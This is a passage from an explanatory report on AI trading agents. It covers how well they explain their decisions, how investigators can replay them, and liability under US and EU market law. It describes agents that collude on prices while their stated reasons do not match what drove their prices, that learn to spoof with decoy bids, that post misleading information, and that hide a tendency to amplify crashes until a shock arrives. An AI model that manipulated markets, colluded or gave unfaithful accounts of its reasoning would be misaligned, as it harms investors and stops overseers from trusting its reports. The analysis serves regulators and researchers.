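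Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared what nine language models wrote with how they set prices in a simulated market for goods. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a perfect cartel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 with two sellers. It wrote openly about cooperating but explained poorly which factors influenced its prices. GPT-5 explained the factors behind its own prices most accurately and still scored 0.56. Lee and Park conclude that regulators have to examine the prices themselves. Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate link between honest reasoning and competitive pricing, but a moderate link would be too weak for a regulator to rely on.

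Other results are more hopeful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to suggest a change to the input that would reverse their decision, then tested the change. Larger models' suggestions worked more often. Karvonen and colleagues found that models could also learn to predict more accurately whether an edit would change their own behaviour, including in settings absent from their training. If a trading model's stated reason for buying is an earnings report, a firm could similarly remove the report and check whether the model still buys.

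### Are human traders any easier to explain?

One objection is that this holds machines to a standard that people don't meet. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They most often preferred the pair furthest to the right, but none of them gave its position as a reason. A trader who says that a share "looked cheap" may also be mistaken about why they bought it, or may be hiding an inside tip.

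On this view, firms should judge an agent by its behaviour in tests, and agents are easier to test than human traders. A firm can easily run a network through the same morning of trading thirty times, changing one fact each time, without the network remembering earlier runs. This is impossible with a human trader, and the firm can learn more from it than from most interviews. Many of the findings above, including those about unreliable explanations, came from tests of this kind.

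No firm can test a strategy in every situation, because the order book alone can take too many forms. A strategy may behave well in a million of them and badly in the next. With a human trader, a manager can use long experience of how people behave to partly predict what the trader would do in untested situations. Managers have much less experience with networks, which may fail in ways that no person would.

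Even an incomplete explanation can help an agent's owner decide what to test. Dispoto and colleagues' surrogate suggests that their agent buys when the best bid is large, so an obvious next test is to show it a large bid that disappears a moment later. If the agent buys anyway, its owner has found a weakness that a spoofer could exploit and that months of profitable trading might not have revealed.

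## After a harmful trade, what can investigators reconstruct?

Investigators can usually establish which orders reached the market and which system sent them. If the firm saved the exact model and all of the model's inputs, they can also rerun the decision and find out which changes to the inputs would have changed it. They may still be unable to determine why training produced that response, or how prices would have moved without the order.

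### Four questions about one order

Suppose an automated system sells 5,000 shares at 10:04 and the price drops sharply. An inquiry has to answer four separate questions.

| Question | Evidence if people wrote the rules | Evidence if an agent learned the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Which orders reached the market? | Order records of the exchange and the firm | The same |
| Which system sent them? | The firm's records linking orders to algorithms | The same, plus the version of the model |
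| What input triggered them? | Logs of the data the system received | The same, plus anything the agent remembered |
| Why did that input lead to that action? | Code, design documents and the programmer | Weights, training records and experiments on the model |

Records usually show the orders and the system that sent them, but not the exact data the system acted on. The exchange knows what its order book contained at each moment, but the firm received that information slightly later. If a large bid disappeared 50 microseconds before the system decided to sell, and the update took 80 microseconds to arrive, the system's data still included the bid when it decided, and only the firm's own log would show this.

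### What firms have to keep

In the EU, the *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), known as RTS 6, sets the main requirements. Firms must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. High-frequency firms must record every order immediately after sending it and keep the record for five years. When a firm makes a material change to its trading software, it must record the date and nature of the change, who made it and who approved it.

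RTS 6 also requires surveillance software that can "read, replay and analyse" past orders and trades. The software lets a firm look for manipulation in those records, but it does not rerun the model that made the decisions. None of the regulation's articles mentions model weights, training data, random seeds or simulator versions.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) partly addressed this in February 2026. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider new tests. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. But a firm could record when it retrained an agent and who approved it, and still overwrite the old weights.

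The briefing is not binding, and ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the broader EU law it supplements, specifically addresses AI. But ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act does not currently list AI-based trading as a high-risk use, so the Act's strictest obligations do not apply.

US regulators also have detailed order and trade data. After the 2010 crash, the SEC required exchanges and brokers to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders, changes, cancellations and trades in US shares and options. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes futures records that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange gives to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). These records identify the buyer's and seller's accounts in each trade.

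The SEC's market access rule also requires brokers that trade directly on exchanges to keep a copy of their supervisory procedures and a written description of their risk controls, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). This requirement covers the limits around a trading system, which a broker could describe fully without saving the weights of the agent inside them.

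The weights take up so little storage that cost is a poor reason not to keep them. The small network described earlier has 50,503 weights, which take up about 0.2 megabytes at four bytes each. A firm that saved a copy every minute of an 8.5-hour trading day would need about 100 megabytes. The inputs need more space, about 49 gigabytes a day before compression if the agent used 400 inputs and made 1,000 decisions a second, but a trading firm could still manage that.

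### Repeating a decision

Investigators who have the exact model, inputs and random state can rerun a decision and check that it produces the recorded order. The random state matters if the agent chooses by chance, like the earlier agent that bought 48 per cent of the time, waited 38 per cent and sold 14 per cent. Its program might draw a number between 0 and 1, buy if the number is below 0.48, wait if it is between 0.48 and 0.86, and sell if it is higher.

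Suppose the program drew 0.91 and sold. An investigator who made a new draw would see a sale only about one time in seven. But computers usually produce these random numbers with a formula that starts from a seed. With the same seed and the same number of earlier draws, the program will produce 0.91 again.

For some agents, investigators also need to restore the memory. A recurrent network's decision at 10:04 depends on its summary of earlier observations as well as the order book at that moment. To reproduce the decision, investigators need either a saved copy of that summary or every observation since the network was last reset.

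Hardware can cause small differences too. Computers round results, so another processor that adds the same numbers in a different order may get a slightly different total. This rarely matters, but it can change a decision when two actions have almost equal scores.

Once the replay matches the record, investigators can run counterfactual tests on the decision, and attribution methods can suggest which inputs to vary first.

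### What breaks a replay

An agent that keeps learning after a harmful trade can overwrite the weights that led to it. Suppose the agent valued buying at 2.235 and waiting at 2.1, so it bought. The purchase lost money, and the next update lowered the value of buying to 2.0. An investigator who reran the decision with the updated weights would find that the agent waits.

Periodic retraining causes the same problem if the firm doesn't save each version. Nasdaq, for example, planned to retrain its waiting-time policy every week. If an outside supplier runs the model, the supplier may hold the only copy. The trading firm is still fully responsible under RTS 6, and ESMA says outsourcing contracts should give the firm access to data, test documents and records.

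Even a perfect replay reproduces only the agent's decisions. It can show that the agent would have waited if it had owned fewer shares, but not how the price would then have moved. The orders recorded after 10:04 came from traders who had already seen the sale, and a simulator can only estimate what those traders would have done without it.

### Knight Capital: a readable failure

Investigators had none of these problems with Knight Capital, a US broker whose order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The router normally split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC, Knight had updated the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

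The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders with this setting started the old function when they reached that server.

Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and not retested Power Peg, so the server kept sending orders for shares that Knight's customers had already received. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

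The SEC could therefore identify the orders, the server, the setting that triggered the orders and the missing counter that would have stopped them. It could also identify what would have prevented the loss, such as a second technician checking the servers.

Knight's staff could not work this out while it was happening. The unwanted shares collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

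### The flash crash: readable rules and a disputed cause

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the SEC and the CFTC published their staff's findings that September.

The report focuses on a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Kirilenko and colleagues quote the report's description of the selling algorithm, which aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

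That rule is easy to understand, but its effect depended on other traders. If they traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed those contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, the algorithm would aim to sell 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer had appeared.

The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By then, fewer than 1,050 contracts remained on the buy side of the order book, less than 1 per cent of the amount at the start of the day. The exchange paused trading for five seconds, and the E-mini's price stabilised and then began to recover.

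Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded from the report that "there was no one culprit" in *Crash Cart* (2010). He pointed to worrying news from Europe, scarce buyers and the large sale. Researchers have since disagreed about how the parts fit together, despite having very detailed data:

- Kirilenko and colleagues used account-level records of every E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The combined net holdings of these traders and other short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale.
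- Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash* (2019), present what they describe as "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down. The seller then had to rely on buyers in a single market.
- In 2015 the US government alleged that Navinder Sarao's spoofing had contributed to the crash, as Peterson (2015), in *More on “Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?*, describes. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but that did not settle what caused the crash.
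- Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, analysed the whole order book to the millisecond. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash and instead blamed market conditions and the way the large sale was carried out, according to findknowdo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*.

Analysts disagreed even about the seller's own orders. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never sent orders designed to trade immediately, while Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders were.

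Better order data can settle a disagreement like that, but it can't show what would have happened without the sale or without Sarao. Investigators would need to know how thousands of other traders would have responded. The crash may also have required both nervous traders and a large sale, in which case neither was the sole cause. Because traders react to one another, investigators can fail to trace a cause even when they can read every rule involved.

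### A spoofing inquiry into a learned agent

Suppose an exchange notices a suspicious pattern in the orders of a firm that uses a learned market-making agent. The agent did the same thing 40 times in one day. While it owned shares, it posted a bid for 20,000 more just below the best bid, sold its shares after the price rose, and cancelled the bid within two seconds.

| Step | Evidence | What investigators can learn | What remains unknown |
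|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the sequence | Exchange order records | The timing and size of every bid, sale and cancellation | Whether the bids had an honest purpose |
| Identify the system | The firm's order and change records | Which agent sent the orders, and who approved its last update | The agent's exact weights, unless the firm saved them |
| Recover the inputs | Logs of market data, inventory and the agent's memory | What the agent received before each bid | Which inputs mattered |
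| Replay the decisions | Exact weights and random state | Which changes would have prevented the bids | Why training favoured these responses |
| Repeat the training | Reward, permitted actions, data, seeds and simulator | Whether misleading bids were profitable in training | Whether real traders reacted in the same way |
| Measure the effect | Prices after the bids and at similar moments without them | The average price change that followed a bid | What the price would have done without a particular bid |

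The replay could provide strong evidence. A market maker that already owns shares normally bids for fewer, so a very large bid is odd. If investigators set the agent's inventory to zero and it no longer posts the bid in 38 of the 40 cases, the bid usually depended on having shares to sell. This would fit spoofing, but the agent might instead have learned a faulty response to inventory that had nothing to do with misleading anyone.

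Repeating the training could help distinguish between these explanations. Investigators might train 20 agents with different seeds in the firm's original simulator, then another 20 in a version where other traders ignore the order book. If 15 agents learn the pattern in the original and none in the altered version, the bids were probably profitable because other traders reacted to them. If the firm has since replaced its simulator, investigators can't be sure that agents trained in the new one would learn the same strategy.

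The effect on real traders is harder to establish. Suppose the price rose by an average of 2 cents in the second after each bid, and by 0.5 cents at many similar moments without a bid. If one-second price changes have a standard deviation of 3 cents, the standard error for 40 independent bids is about 0.47 cents, so the 1.5-cent gap is unlikely to be luck. But the agent may have posted its bids when a rise was already likely, so some of the gap might have appeared without them. Ordinary price changes are also larger than the gap, so investigators could not tell how much of any single rise the bid had caused.

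Investigators would also need evidence about the people involved. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes four scenarios: AI as a victim of manipulation, unintended consequences of a more traditional kind, conscious misuse by people, and misconduct by an autonomous agent. The 40 episodes might look the same in the order records whether a developer had deliberately rewarded the pattern or the agent had found it alone. Emails, test results and earlier versions of the reward could help investigators tell which had happened, though proving intent raises further legal problems.

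If the firm had kept only what RTS 6 explicitly requires, investigators might be unable to go further than identifying the system. They could still test a later version of the agent, but if it didn't spoof, they would not know whether the original had never spoofed or retraining had removed the behaviour.

### Enforcement so far

No widely known public enforcement case has centered on a strategy that a trading agent learned by itself. In the Coscia spoofing case, prosecutors could call the programmer to explain the design. Knight's failure came from old code and a missed server. Knight settled with the SEC for $12 million in the agency's first action under the market access rule, without admitting or denying most of the findings.

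A learned agent may have broken the rules even though no case is known. Order records alone do not show whether a person or a training process chose the strategy, and a settlement may leave out how a model worked. A regulator could also charge the firm with inadequate controls, as the SEC did with Knight, without having to establish why the agent sent the orders.

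## Who is responsible when nobody intended the strategy?

No court can punish a trading agent, so responsibility for a harmful trade has to fall on a firm or its employees. US law on spoofing depends on what a person intended, and if an agent learned to spoof by itself, nobody may have had the required intent. The EU defines manipulative orders mainly by their effect, so a firm can break EU rules without anyone meaning to.

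### What US law requires

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main US law on futures, bans three disruptive practices in one paragraph and applies a different test for state of mind to each. Govinfo's *Prohibited transactions* reproduces the paragraph.

| Practice | What the trader must have had in mind |
|---|---|
| Violating bids or offers, such as paying more than the lowest available offer | Nothing in particular |
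| Disrupting trading in the closing period, which sets the settlement price | "Intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading |
| Spoofing | "Intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" |

WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices* explains that the first is a strict liability offence, so a trader can commit it without being at fault. At the other extreme is spoofing, which the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) interprets as requiring intent "beyond recklessness", so careless trading is not enough. But the trader doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone, and a single order can break the rule. Cancelling an order in good faith while trying to complete a trade is lawful.

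Recklessness means a departure from ordinary care so extreme that it is "very difficult to believe the actor was not aware" of it. It can be enough for liability under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, if the defendant knew of the danger of misleading other traders or the danger was too obvious to miss. A 2011 CFTC rule against manipulative devices also covers reckless conduct in futures markets. The same false bid might therefore break one of these rules but not the ban on spoofing.

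Real purchases and sales are harder to challenge as manipulation than false bids, which a trader places with the intention of cancelling them. Bathaee cites courts that treat open-market trades as manipulation only if the trader meant to distort the price and had no legitimate economic reason to trade. Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent bought for 20 steps and then sold everything, without posting any false bids. Its owner could argue that it traded to make a profit, as other traders do.

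### What EU law requires

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), treats an order as manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or if it holds the price at an "abnormal or artificial level". The definition covers algorithmic orders and cancellations, and the part quoted here does not mention intent.

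A trader can avoid liability by showing a legitimate reason for the order, but only if the order also followed a market practice that the national regulator has formally accepted. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2024) adds that a practice accepted in one market is not automatically accepted in another.

A different test applies to spreading misleading information, which is market manipulation only if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that the information was misleading. This test would probably cover Byrd's second agent, which chose the tone of social media posts. An owner who let it publish invented facts without any checks could hardly use not having read the posts as a defence.

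Intent still matters for the most serious penalties. EU law requires member states to make serious market manipulation a crime only when it is intentional. The effect-based definition mainly supports fines and other administrative penalties.

### One agent, four versions of the facts

The market-making agent described earlier posted a bid for 20,000 shares while it already owned some, sold those it owned after the price rose and then cancelled the bid. The firm had trained it only to make a profit. It could do the same with futures in Chicago and shares in New York and Frankfurt. The table shows how the tests would apply to four versions of the case. These results are predictions, because no known case has applied the tests to a learned strategy.

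| What the firm did | US ban on spoofing | US rules that cover recklessness | EU definition of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested the agent carefully and knew nothing | Probably not broken | Probably not broken | Probably broken |
| Saw the pattern in testing and launched anyway | Arguable | Probably broken | Probably broken |
| Did no testing | Probably not broken | Arguable | Probably broken |
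| Kept the agent running after an alert | Arguable | Probably broken if it ignored the alert | Probably broken |

In the first version, the agent cancelled its bids, but nobody intended it to. Prosecutors had much more evidence of intent in the Coscia case. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the software to act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders after a set time, when someone began to fill them, or once the small orders had traded. Coscia's ratio of orders to fills was 1,600 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for other traders. An agent's records might contain a similar ratio, but it would not show what anyone at the firm wanted.

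The EU regulator would have an easier task. It would have to show that the bids were likely to mislead other traders, but not that anyone at the firm had planned to mislead them.

Suppose a test report showed that the agent cancelled 39 of its 40 large bids as soon as it had sold its shares, and the head of trading read the report and approved the launch. The head of trading knew what would happen, which is close to intending it. US law on civil wrongs often treats people as intending a result that they know is substantially certain. But in a futures case that Bathaee cites, the court held that knowing a trade might affect prices was not enough for manipulation. The case would be weaker still if the tester had seen the pattern but never told the head of trading, because no one person would have both known about the pattern and approved the launch.

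A firm that did no testing looks more blameworthy than one that tested carefully, but negligence is not enough to establish spoofing. Whether the firm was reckless depends on how obvious the danger was and, in some courts, also on what the firm was actually aware of. In 2018 a developer could plausibly have been surprised that an agent rewarded for profit learned to spoof. Such surprise is less plausible now that Byrd's experiment and Cartea and colleagues' analysis have shown how this can happen.

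The second and third versions show how a rule based only on intent can reward a firm for not knowing what its agent does. Under the ban on spoofing, a firm that tests its agent and finds the pattern is in more legal danger than one that never tests it.

The fourth version limits that reward. US courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge if a person believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Bathaee suggests this could apply to a trader who sees an agent constantly placing and cancelling orders but neither monitors nor limits it. A firm that switched off its alerts would fit that description better than one that let the agent run for an hour while engineers investigated. In the EU, a firm that professionally executes trades must also report reasonable suspicions of manipulation "without delay", so failing to report them could be a separate breach.

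### Does opacity defeat intent and causation?

Bathaee argues that opaque AI undermines two concepts that much of US law depends on. To show how one of them, intent, fails, he imagines a neural network that trades shares and controls a Twitter account. Its designer gives it only the goal of making a profit. The network learns to place and withdraw orders rapidly and to repost news before and after it trades, though the designer can't tell what the reposts contribute. One of the shares then crashes, the network makes money and investors sue.

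The investors must prove that the designer intended to deceive or manipulate, or was at least reckless. With an ordinary program, a court could infer the purpose from the instructions. Here the only instruction was lawful, and a court can infer little about what the designer wanted from the network's behaviour. Bathaee concludes that if the test is whether the creator intended the effect, "there will almost never be any liability".

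Courts usually limit liability to harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Bathaee argues that if the creator of a network could not predict what it would do, a reasonable person could not have predicted it either, so the test for causation is not met.

Victims face a difficulty too, because in a fraud case they often have to show that they relied on the deception. If a firm's neural network bought shares after a false bid appeared, the firm must prove that the bid influenced the network. Without a copy of the network from that moment, it may be unable to. When two opaque agents trade with each other, it could therefore be impossible to prove either the intent of one side or the reliance of the other.

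The argument that a firm could not foresee its agent's conduct is weaker than the argument that it did not intend it. A firm may be unable to predict a particular bid, but it can foresee that an agent rewarded only for profit may learn to mislead other traders if doing so is profitable. The firm does not have to predict the specific act to be responsible for it.

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale for liability, based on how closely people supervise the AI and how well they can understand it. Ordinary tests of intent and causation would still apply to a transparent system under close supervision. With less supervision, courts could require a lack of reasonable care instead of intent. For an opaque system acting alone, they would consider whether the harm was a conceivable result of deploying such a system, even if nobody could have foreseen the particular strategy.

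He rejects strict liability as a general rule for AI but accepts its equivalent in the most dangerous settings. One of his examples is an AI that acts autonomously in a "highly interconnected market". A learned trading agent on a major exchange fits that description well, so his proposal would be much stricter for trading than his general argument suggests.

Azzutti and Stiehl, summarising their work with Ringe, also conclude that liability based on intent and causation may "cease to function" when trading algorithms are autonomous and opaque. They are concerned too about new forms of abuse that an agent might discover before any legislator had described them. A list of banned practices would not cover these, so a general definition such as the EU's would be more useful.

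The criticism of intent applies more strongly to the US ban on spoofing than to the EU's definition of manipulative orders. Causation is also less of an obstacle in the EU, because a regulator can rely on orders that were "likely" to mislead. It doesn't have to prove that a particular bid moved the price, which may not be possible even with good records.

Azzutti and Stiehl point out that the law already requires trading algorithms to be predictable, controllable and explainable. If regulators enforced that requirement strictly, some firms could be in breach as soon as they deployed an agent they did not understand. The practical difficulty is deciding how much explanation is enough.

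### Ways to assign responsibility

Strict liability would make a firm pay for its agent's manipulation however careful the firm had been. Victims would not need to prove what anyone intended, and the firm would have good reason to limit what the agent could do. Bathaee objects that a firm cannot take precautions or buy suitable insurance against harm it can't foresee. Large firms might accept the risk, while smaller ones stayed out of the market. The objection is less convincing for trading than for AI in general, because a firm can cap a trading agent's orders, restrict its right to cancel them or choose not to use it.

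Defining the offence is a bigger problem. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but someone still has to decide which orders were manipulative. Anyone can check whether a trader paid more than the lowest available offer, but a false bid can look exactly like a real bid from a trader who changed their mind. If a regulator's software wrongly flagged one in 10,000 honest sequences of orders, a market maker that produced a million of them a day would face 100 false accusations daily.

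A negligence standard would protect a firm that took reasonable care, but courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for an agent that nobody can test in every market condition. The firm would also hold most of the evidence. Bathaee would partly correct this by requiring the user of an autonomous, opaque system to justify its decisions in some kinds of case. People harmed by a careful firm's agent would still receive nothing. Making the firm return its profit might not help them much, since Byrd's spoofing agent gained far less than the fast traders lost.

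A duty to supervise makes poor control an offence in itself, as in the SEC's case against Knight Capital. It also leaves firms with much less to gain from not knowing what an agent is doing, because failing to test or monitor it becomes a breach.

In *Trading bots are evolving*, Butler reports that Filippo Annunziata, a professor of financial markets law at Bocconi University, suggests building circuit breakers into trading AI to stop it before manipulation becomes a risk. But a circuit breaker has to detect the risk first, and a supervisor watching the orders sees the same ambiguous pattern as the exchange. Firms may also produce impressive documents without controlling the agent any better.

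Personal liability gives one manager a strong reason to insist on proper tests. Shareholders bear most of the fines on a firm, although they had no part in the decision. The Market Abuse Regulation already covers people who take part in a company's decision to manipulate a market, in accordance with national law. In Britain, regulators can also penalise a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

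Rules that hold a manager personally liable for a trading agent can make that manager a scapegoat for a strategy nobody could have foreseen. A firm might even choose someone with little influence to approve the agent. Personal liability is fair only if the manager had the authority and information to delay the launch, limit the agent or switch it off.

The EU defines manipulation by its effect, which avoids most of these questions about fault. Butler reports a similar idea for new laws that would hold those who deploy AI responsible for manipulation even if they did not mean to mislead investors. The main drawback is the risk to lawful traders. When the CFTC consulted on its guidance, an industry group argued that without a test of manipulative intent, some legitimate trading would be "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned conduct.

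The group gave the example of a trader who orders more than they need to be sure of getting enough, then cancels what is left. Someone who needs 1,000 contracts might bid for 1,500, which overstates demand by half even though the trader has no wish to deceive anyone. If such orders became risky, traders might post fewer of them. Market makers might quote smaller amounts or wider spreads, and investors would pay for that on every trade. The CFTC declined to add a test of manipulative intent, but many of these orders still fall outside the ban on spoofing because it requires an intent to cancel.

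Harm can be difficult to define. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a trader who manipulated a benchmark, a reference price that determines payments under other contracts. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained much more from the benchmark. The traders' total gains, including the manipulator's gain from the benchmark, went up. The likely losers were people on the other side of contracts tied to the benchmark, who might not have traded in that market. A regulator that looked only at the traders' total gains could mistake the manipulation for an improvement.

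These rules can work together. Intent is a reasonable condition for sending someone to prison, but not for requiring a firm to stop an agent or pay a fine. A duty to supervise, with fines for manipulative effects, would cover many of the cases that a rule based on intent misses. The fines would have to allow for honest mistakes, because a firm that could be ruined by a fine for an ambiguous cancellation will post fewer orders.

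### Collusion without an agreement

Most competition law cannot cover agents that learn to hold back from competing. The US Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law bans agreements and concerted practices between companies. Both laws normally require some contact or understanding between rivals. Dou and colleagues' speculators had neither. Each responded to past prices in the way that had earned it the most.

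The law stops there partly because courts would struggle to say what a firm should have done instead. A company cannot reasonably ignore its rivals, and if a court told it to compete harder, it would have little idea what to change. The problem is worse in trading, where every large investor limits its orders to avoid moving the price. A ban on holding back could in effect require a firm to buy more shares than it wants.

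Itay Goldstein, one of the economists behind those experiments, told Butler that the usual way to detect collusion does not work because the agents are "not sending emails, they're not meeting with each other". He said regulation "has to step up and find new strategies".

A regulator could instead judge agents by how they react to each other. It could repeat Dou and colleagues' test on copies of two firms' agents, forcing one to trade too much and checking whether the other punished it. This test would miss agents that held back only because of biased learning. A rule against high profits would catch those agents too, but it would also catch firms that were simply good at forecasting.

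The EU's definition of manipulation might cover some of this conduct even without an agreement, because it includes behaviour that holds a price at an artificial level. The planning agents that created bubbles fit this definition fairly well, since their purchases pushed the price above the asset's value. The definition is much harder to apply to agents that buy too little, because a regulator would have to argue that a trader manipulates the price by not using everything it knows, although traders normally have no duty to trade at all.

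Responsibility could be easier to establish when rival firms buy their agents from the same supplier. If two rivals bought the same agent knowing that it would hold back against copies of itself, a court might infer an understanding between them from those purchases. Firms that trained their agents separately would leave no such evidence.

### Does the law need to change?

Annunziata thinks the EU's main rules on market abuse and trading "shouldn't be revised". In his view, supervisors need better tools to find manipulation, not new definitions of it. He compares supervisors to tortoises and manipulators who use algorithms to hares.

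There is a good case that existing EU rules make a firm responsible when its trading agent places orders that mislead other traders. The EU's prohibition on such orders applies to firms, and its definition already covers algorithms. RTS 6 also makes a firm responsible for its trading systems, even when a supplier built them. An agent's owner therefore gains little by saying that nobody programmed the strategy. ESMA's 2026 briefing likewise explains how existing duties apply to AI instead of creating a new offence.

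The reply is weaker for the United States, where regulators can punish poor controls but an investor who sues for securities fraud still has to prove intent or recklessness, and often reliance as well. A firm that was merely negligent might pay a fine to the SEC without compensating the people who lost money. Better tools also do not solve the problem of tacit collusion in either the United States or Europe, because a supervisor who detects it may still find that the firms have broken no rule.

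This is more urgent if agents are already manipulating real markets. In May 2025 an ESMA spokesperson told Butler that AI bots manipulating markets for profit was "a realistic concern", but that ESMA had no specific information or statistics on this "already happening".

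## Could agents that nobody fully understands destabilise markets, and what would stop them?

Agents that learn their own strategies could make a market crash worse, though nobody has publicly traced a crash to one. A market is unstable when it amplifies shocks, such as bad news or one very large sale, instead of absorbing them. These agents might amplify a shock if a tiny change in the data flips one from buying to selling, if many similar agents sell at once, or if an agent has learned that turmoil is profitable.

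Hall (2024) discussed all three in the speech *Monsters in the deep?*. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the UK financial system. He imagined two neural-network traders, "Val", which trades on what an asset is worth, and "Flo", which trades on what other traders are about to do. He was describing possible future systems, not "anything I am seeing in the market today".

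### A small change that flips a decision

In Hall's first example, researchers in 2014 altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, but a neural network then identified it as a gibbon with very high confidence. Hall asks whether a tiny change in prices, accidental or malicious, could switch a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell".

The 400-input network described earlier shows how this might happen. Suppose its score for buying is 0.15 higher than its score for selling, and a change of 1 in any input moves that lead up or down by 0.05. If every input changes by 0.01 in the direction that favours selling, the lead falls by 400 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.2 and the agent sells. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the lead by only √400 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.01.

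An accidental flip is therefore likely only when the two scores are already close. To cause one deliberately, someone would have to know how the network responds and be able to influence many inputs at once. A rival can change the order book by posting orders, but it can't change the agent's inventory or the time of day.

Hall adds that an observer would find it extremely hard to tell whether a sudden switch was an error or a response to real information in prices. Developers can train the network on altered inputs like these, but this protects it best against the kinds of change they anticipated. One flipped decision by an agent that can trade only small amounts would cost its owner some money, but the same mistake by an agent that can trade large amounts, or by a model that many firms share, could move the market.

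### Similar agents that sell together

Val learns from past prices and economic data what an asset should cost, then buys when it is cheap and sells when it is expensive. In calm times this makes prices more accurate. Hall worries about what happens after Val succeeds. Investors move their money to it, human traders leave the market, and firms settle on the same best design. As more money follows the same strategy, firms have to borrow more to maintain their returns. Then an event unlike anything in the training data causes all the agents to make the same mistake at once.

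Hall saw something similar as a young trader in the 1990s. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, was doing so well that banks and other funds hired mathematicians to trade in the same way. After financial crises in Asia and Russia, the fund almost collapsed, and the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. This happened without neural networks. Borrowing made the losses worse. A fund that holds €100 million of assets with only €10 million of its own money loses half of that money when the assets fall by 5 per cent.

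Agents with different forecasts can still sell at the same time if they have similar loss limits. Suppose ten agents hold the same stock, and each sells all its shares once the price falls to its limit. Bad news takes the price from €100 to €98.

| Loss limits | Price fall caused by each agent's sale | Agents that sell | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at €98 | €0.50 | 10 | €93.00 |
| One at each euro from €98 down to €89 | €0.50 | 1 | €97.50 |
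| One at each euro from €98 down to €89 | €1.00 | 10 | €88.00 |

Different limits stop the fall in the second row but not in the third, where each sale is large enough to trigger the next one.

Hall accepts that learned agents could make markets more resilient. If they used different data and settings and traded over different periods, they might respond differently to a shock. He thinks new AI models may well increase variety at first and reduce it later, once firms agree on the best design and can all process the same data. One argument against this is that a crowded strategy earns less on each trade, which gives firms a reason to look for another. Hall expects firms to borrow more instead, as they did in the 1990s. He calls his view an intuition, and the outcome may differ between markets.

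### An agent that gains from turmoil

Val loses money when other traders suddenly rush to sell. Flo, which predicts their orders, could profit from the rush and might therefore learn to make it bigger.

Suppose Flo sells 10,000 borrowed shares after bad news, at an average of €99.50. If this triggers other agents' loss limits, the price drops and Flo buys the shares back at €96, for a profit of €35,000. If it doesn't, the price recovers and Flo buys them back at €100.50, for a loss of €10,000. Selling is profitable on average when the chance of triggering the limits is above 10,000 / 45,000, or about 22 per cent.

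That chance might be 2 per cent on a normal day and 40 per cent after a shock. Flo would then behave well on almost every day and attack the market when it was weakest. Hall likewise says that an incentive to amplify shocks could stay hidden until a shock arrives. Flo's owner would learn little about it from months of ordinary trading records.

This is less far-fetched than when Hall spoke, because simulated planning agents have since learned to create bubbles and sell to trend followers. There may also be other clever agents in the market besides Flo. Hall notes that agents learning together can shape what the others learn, so an agent that keeps learning may behave differently a few months after its owner tested it.

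### Simulated runs on a fund

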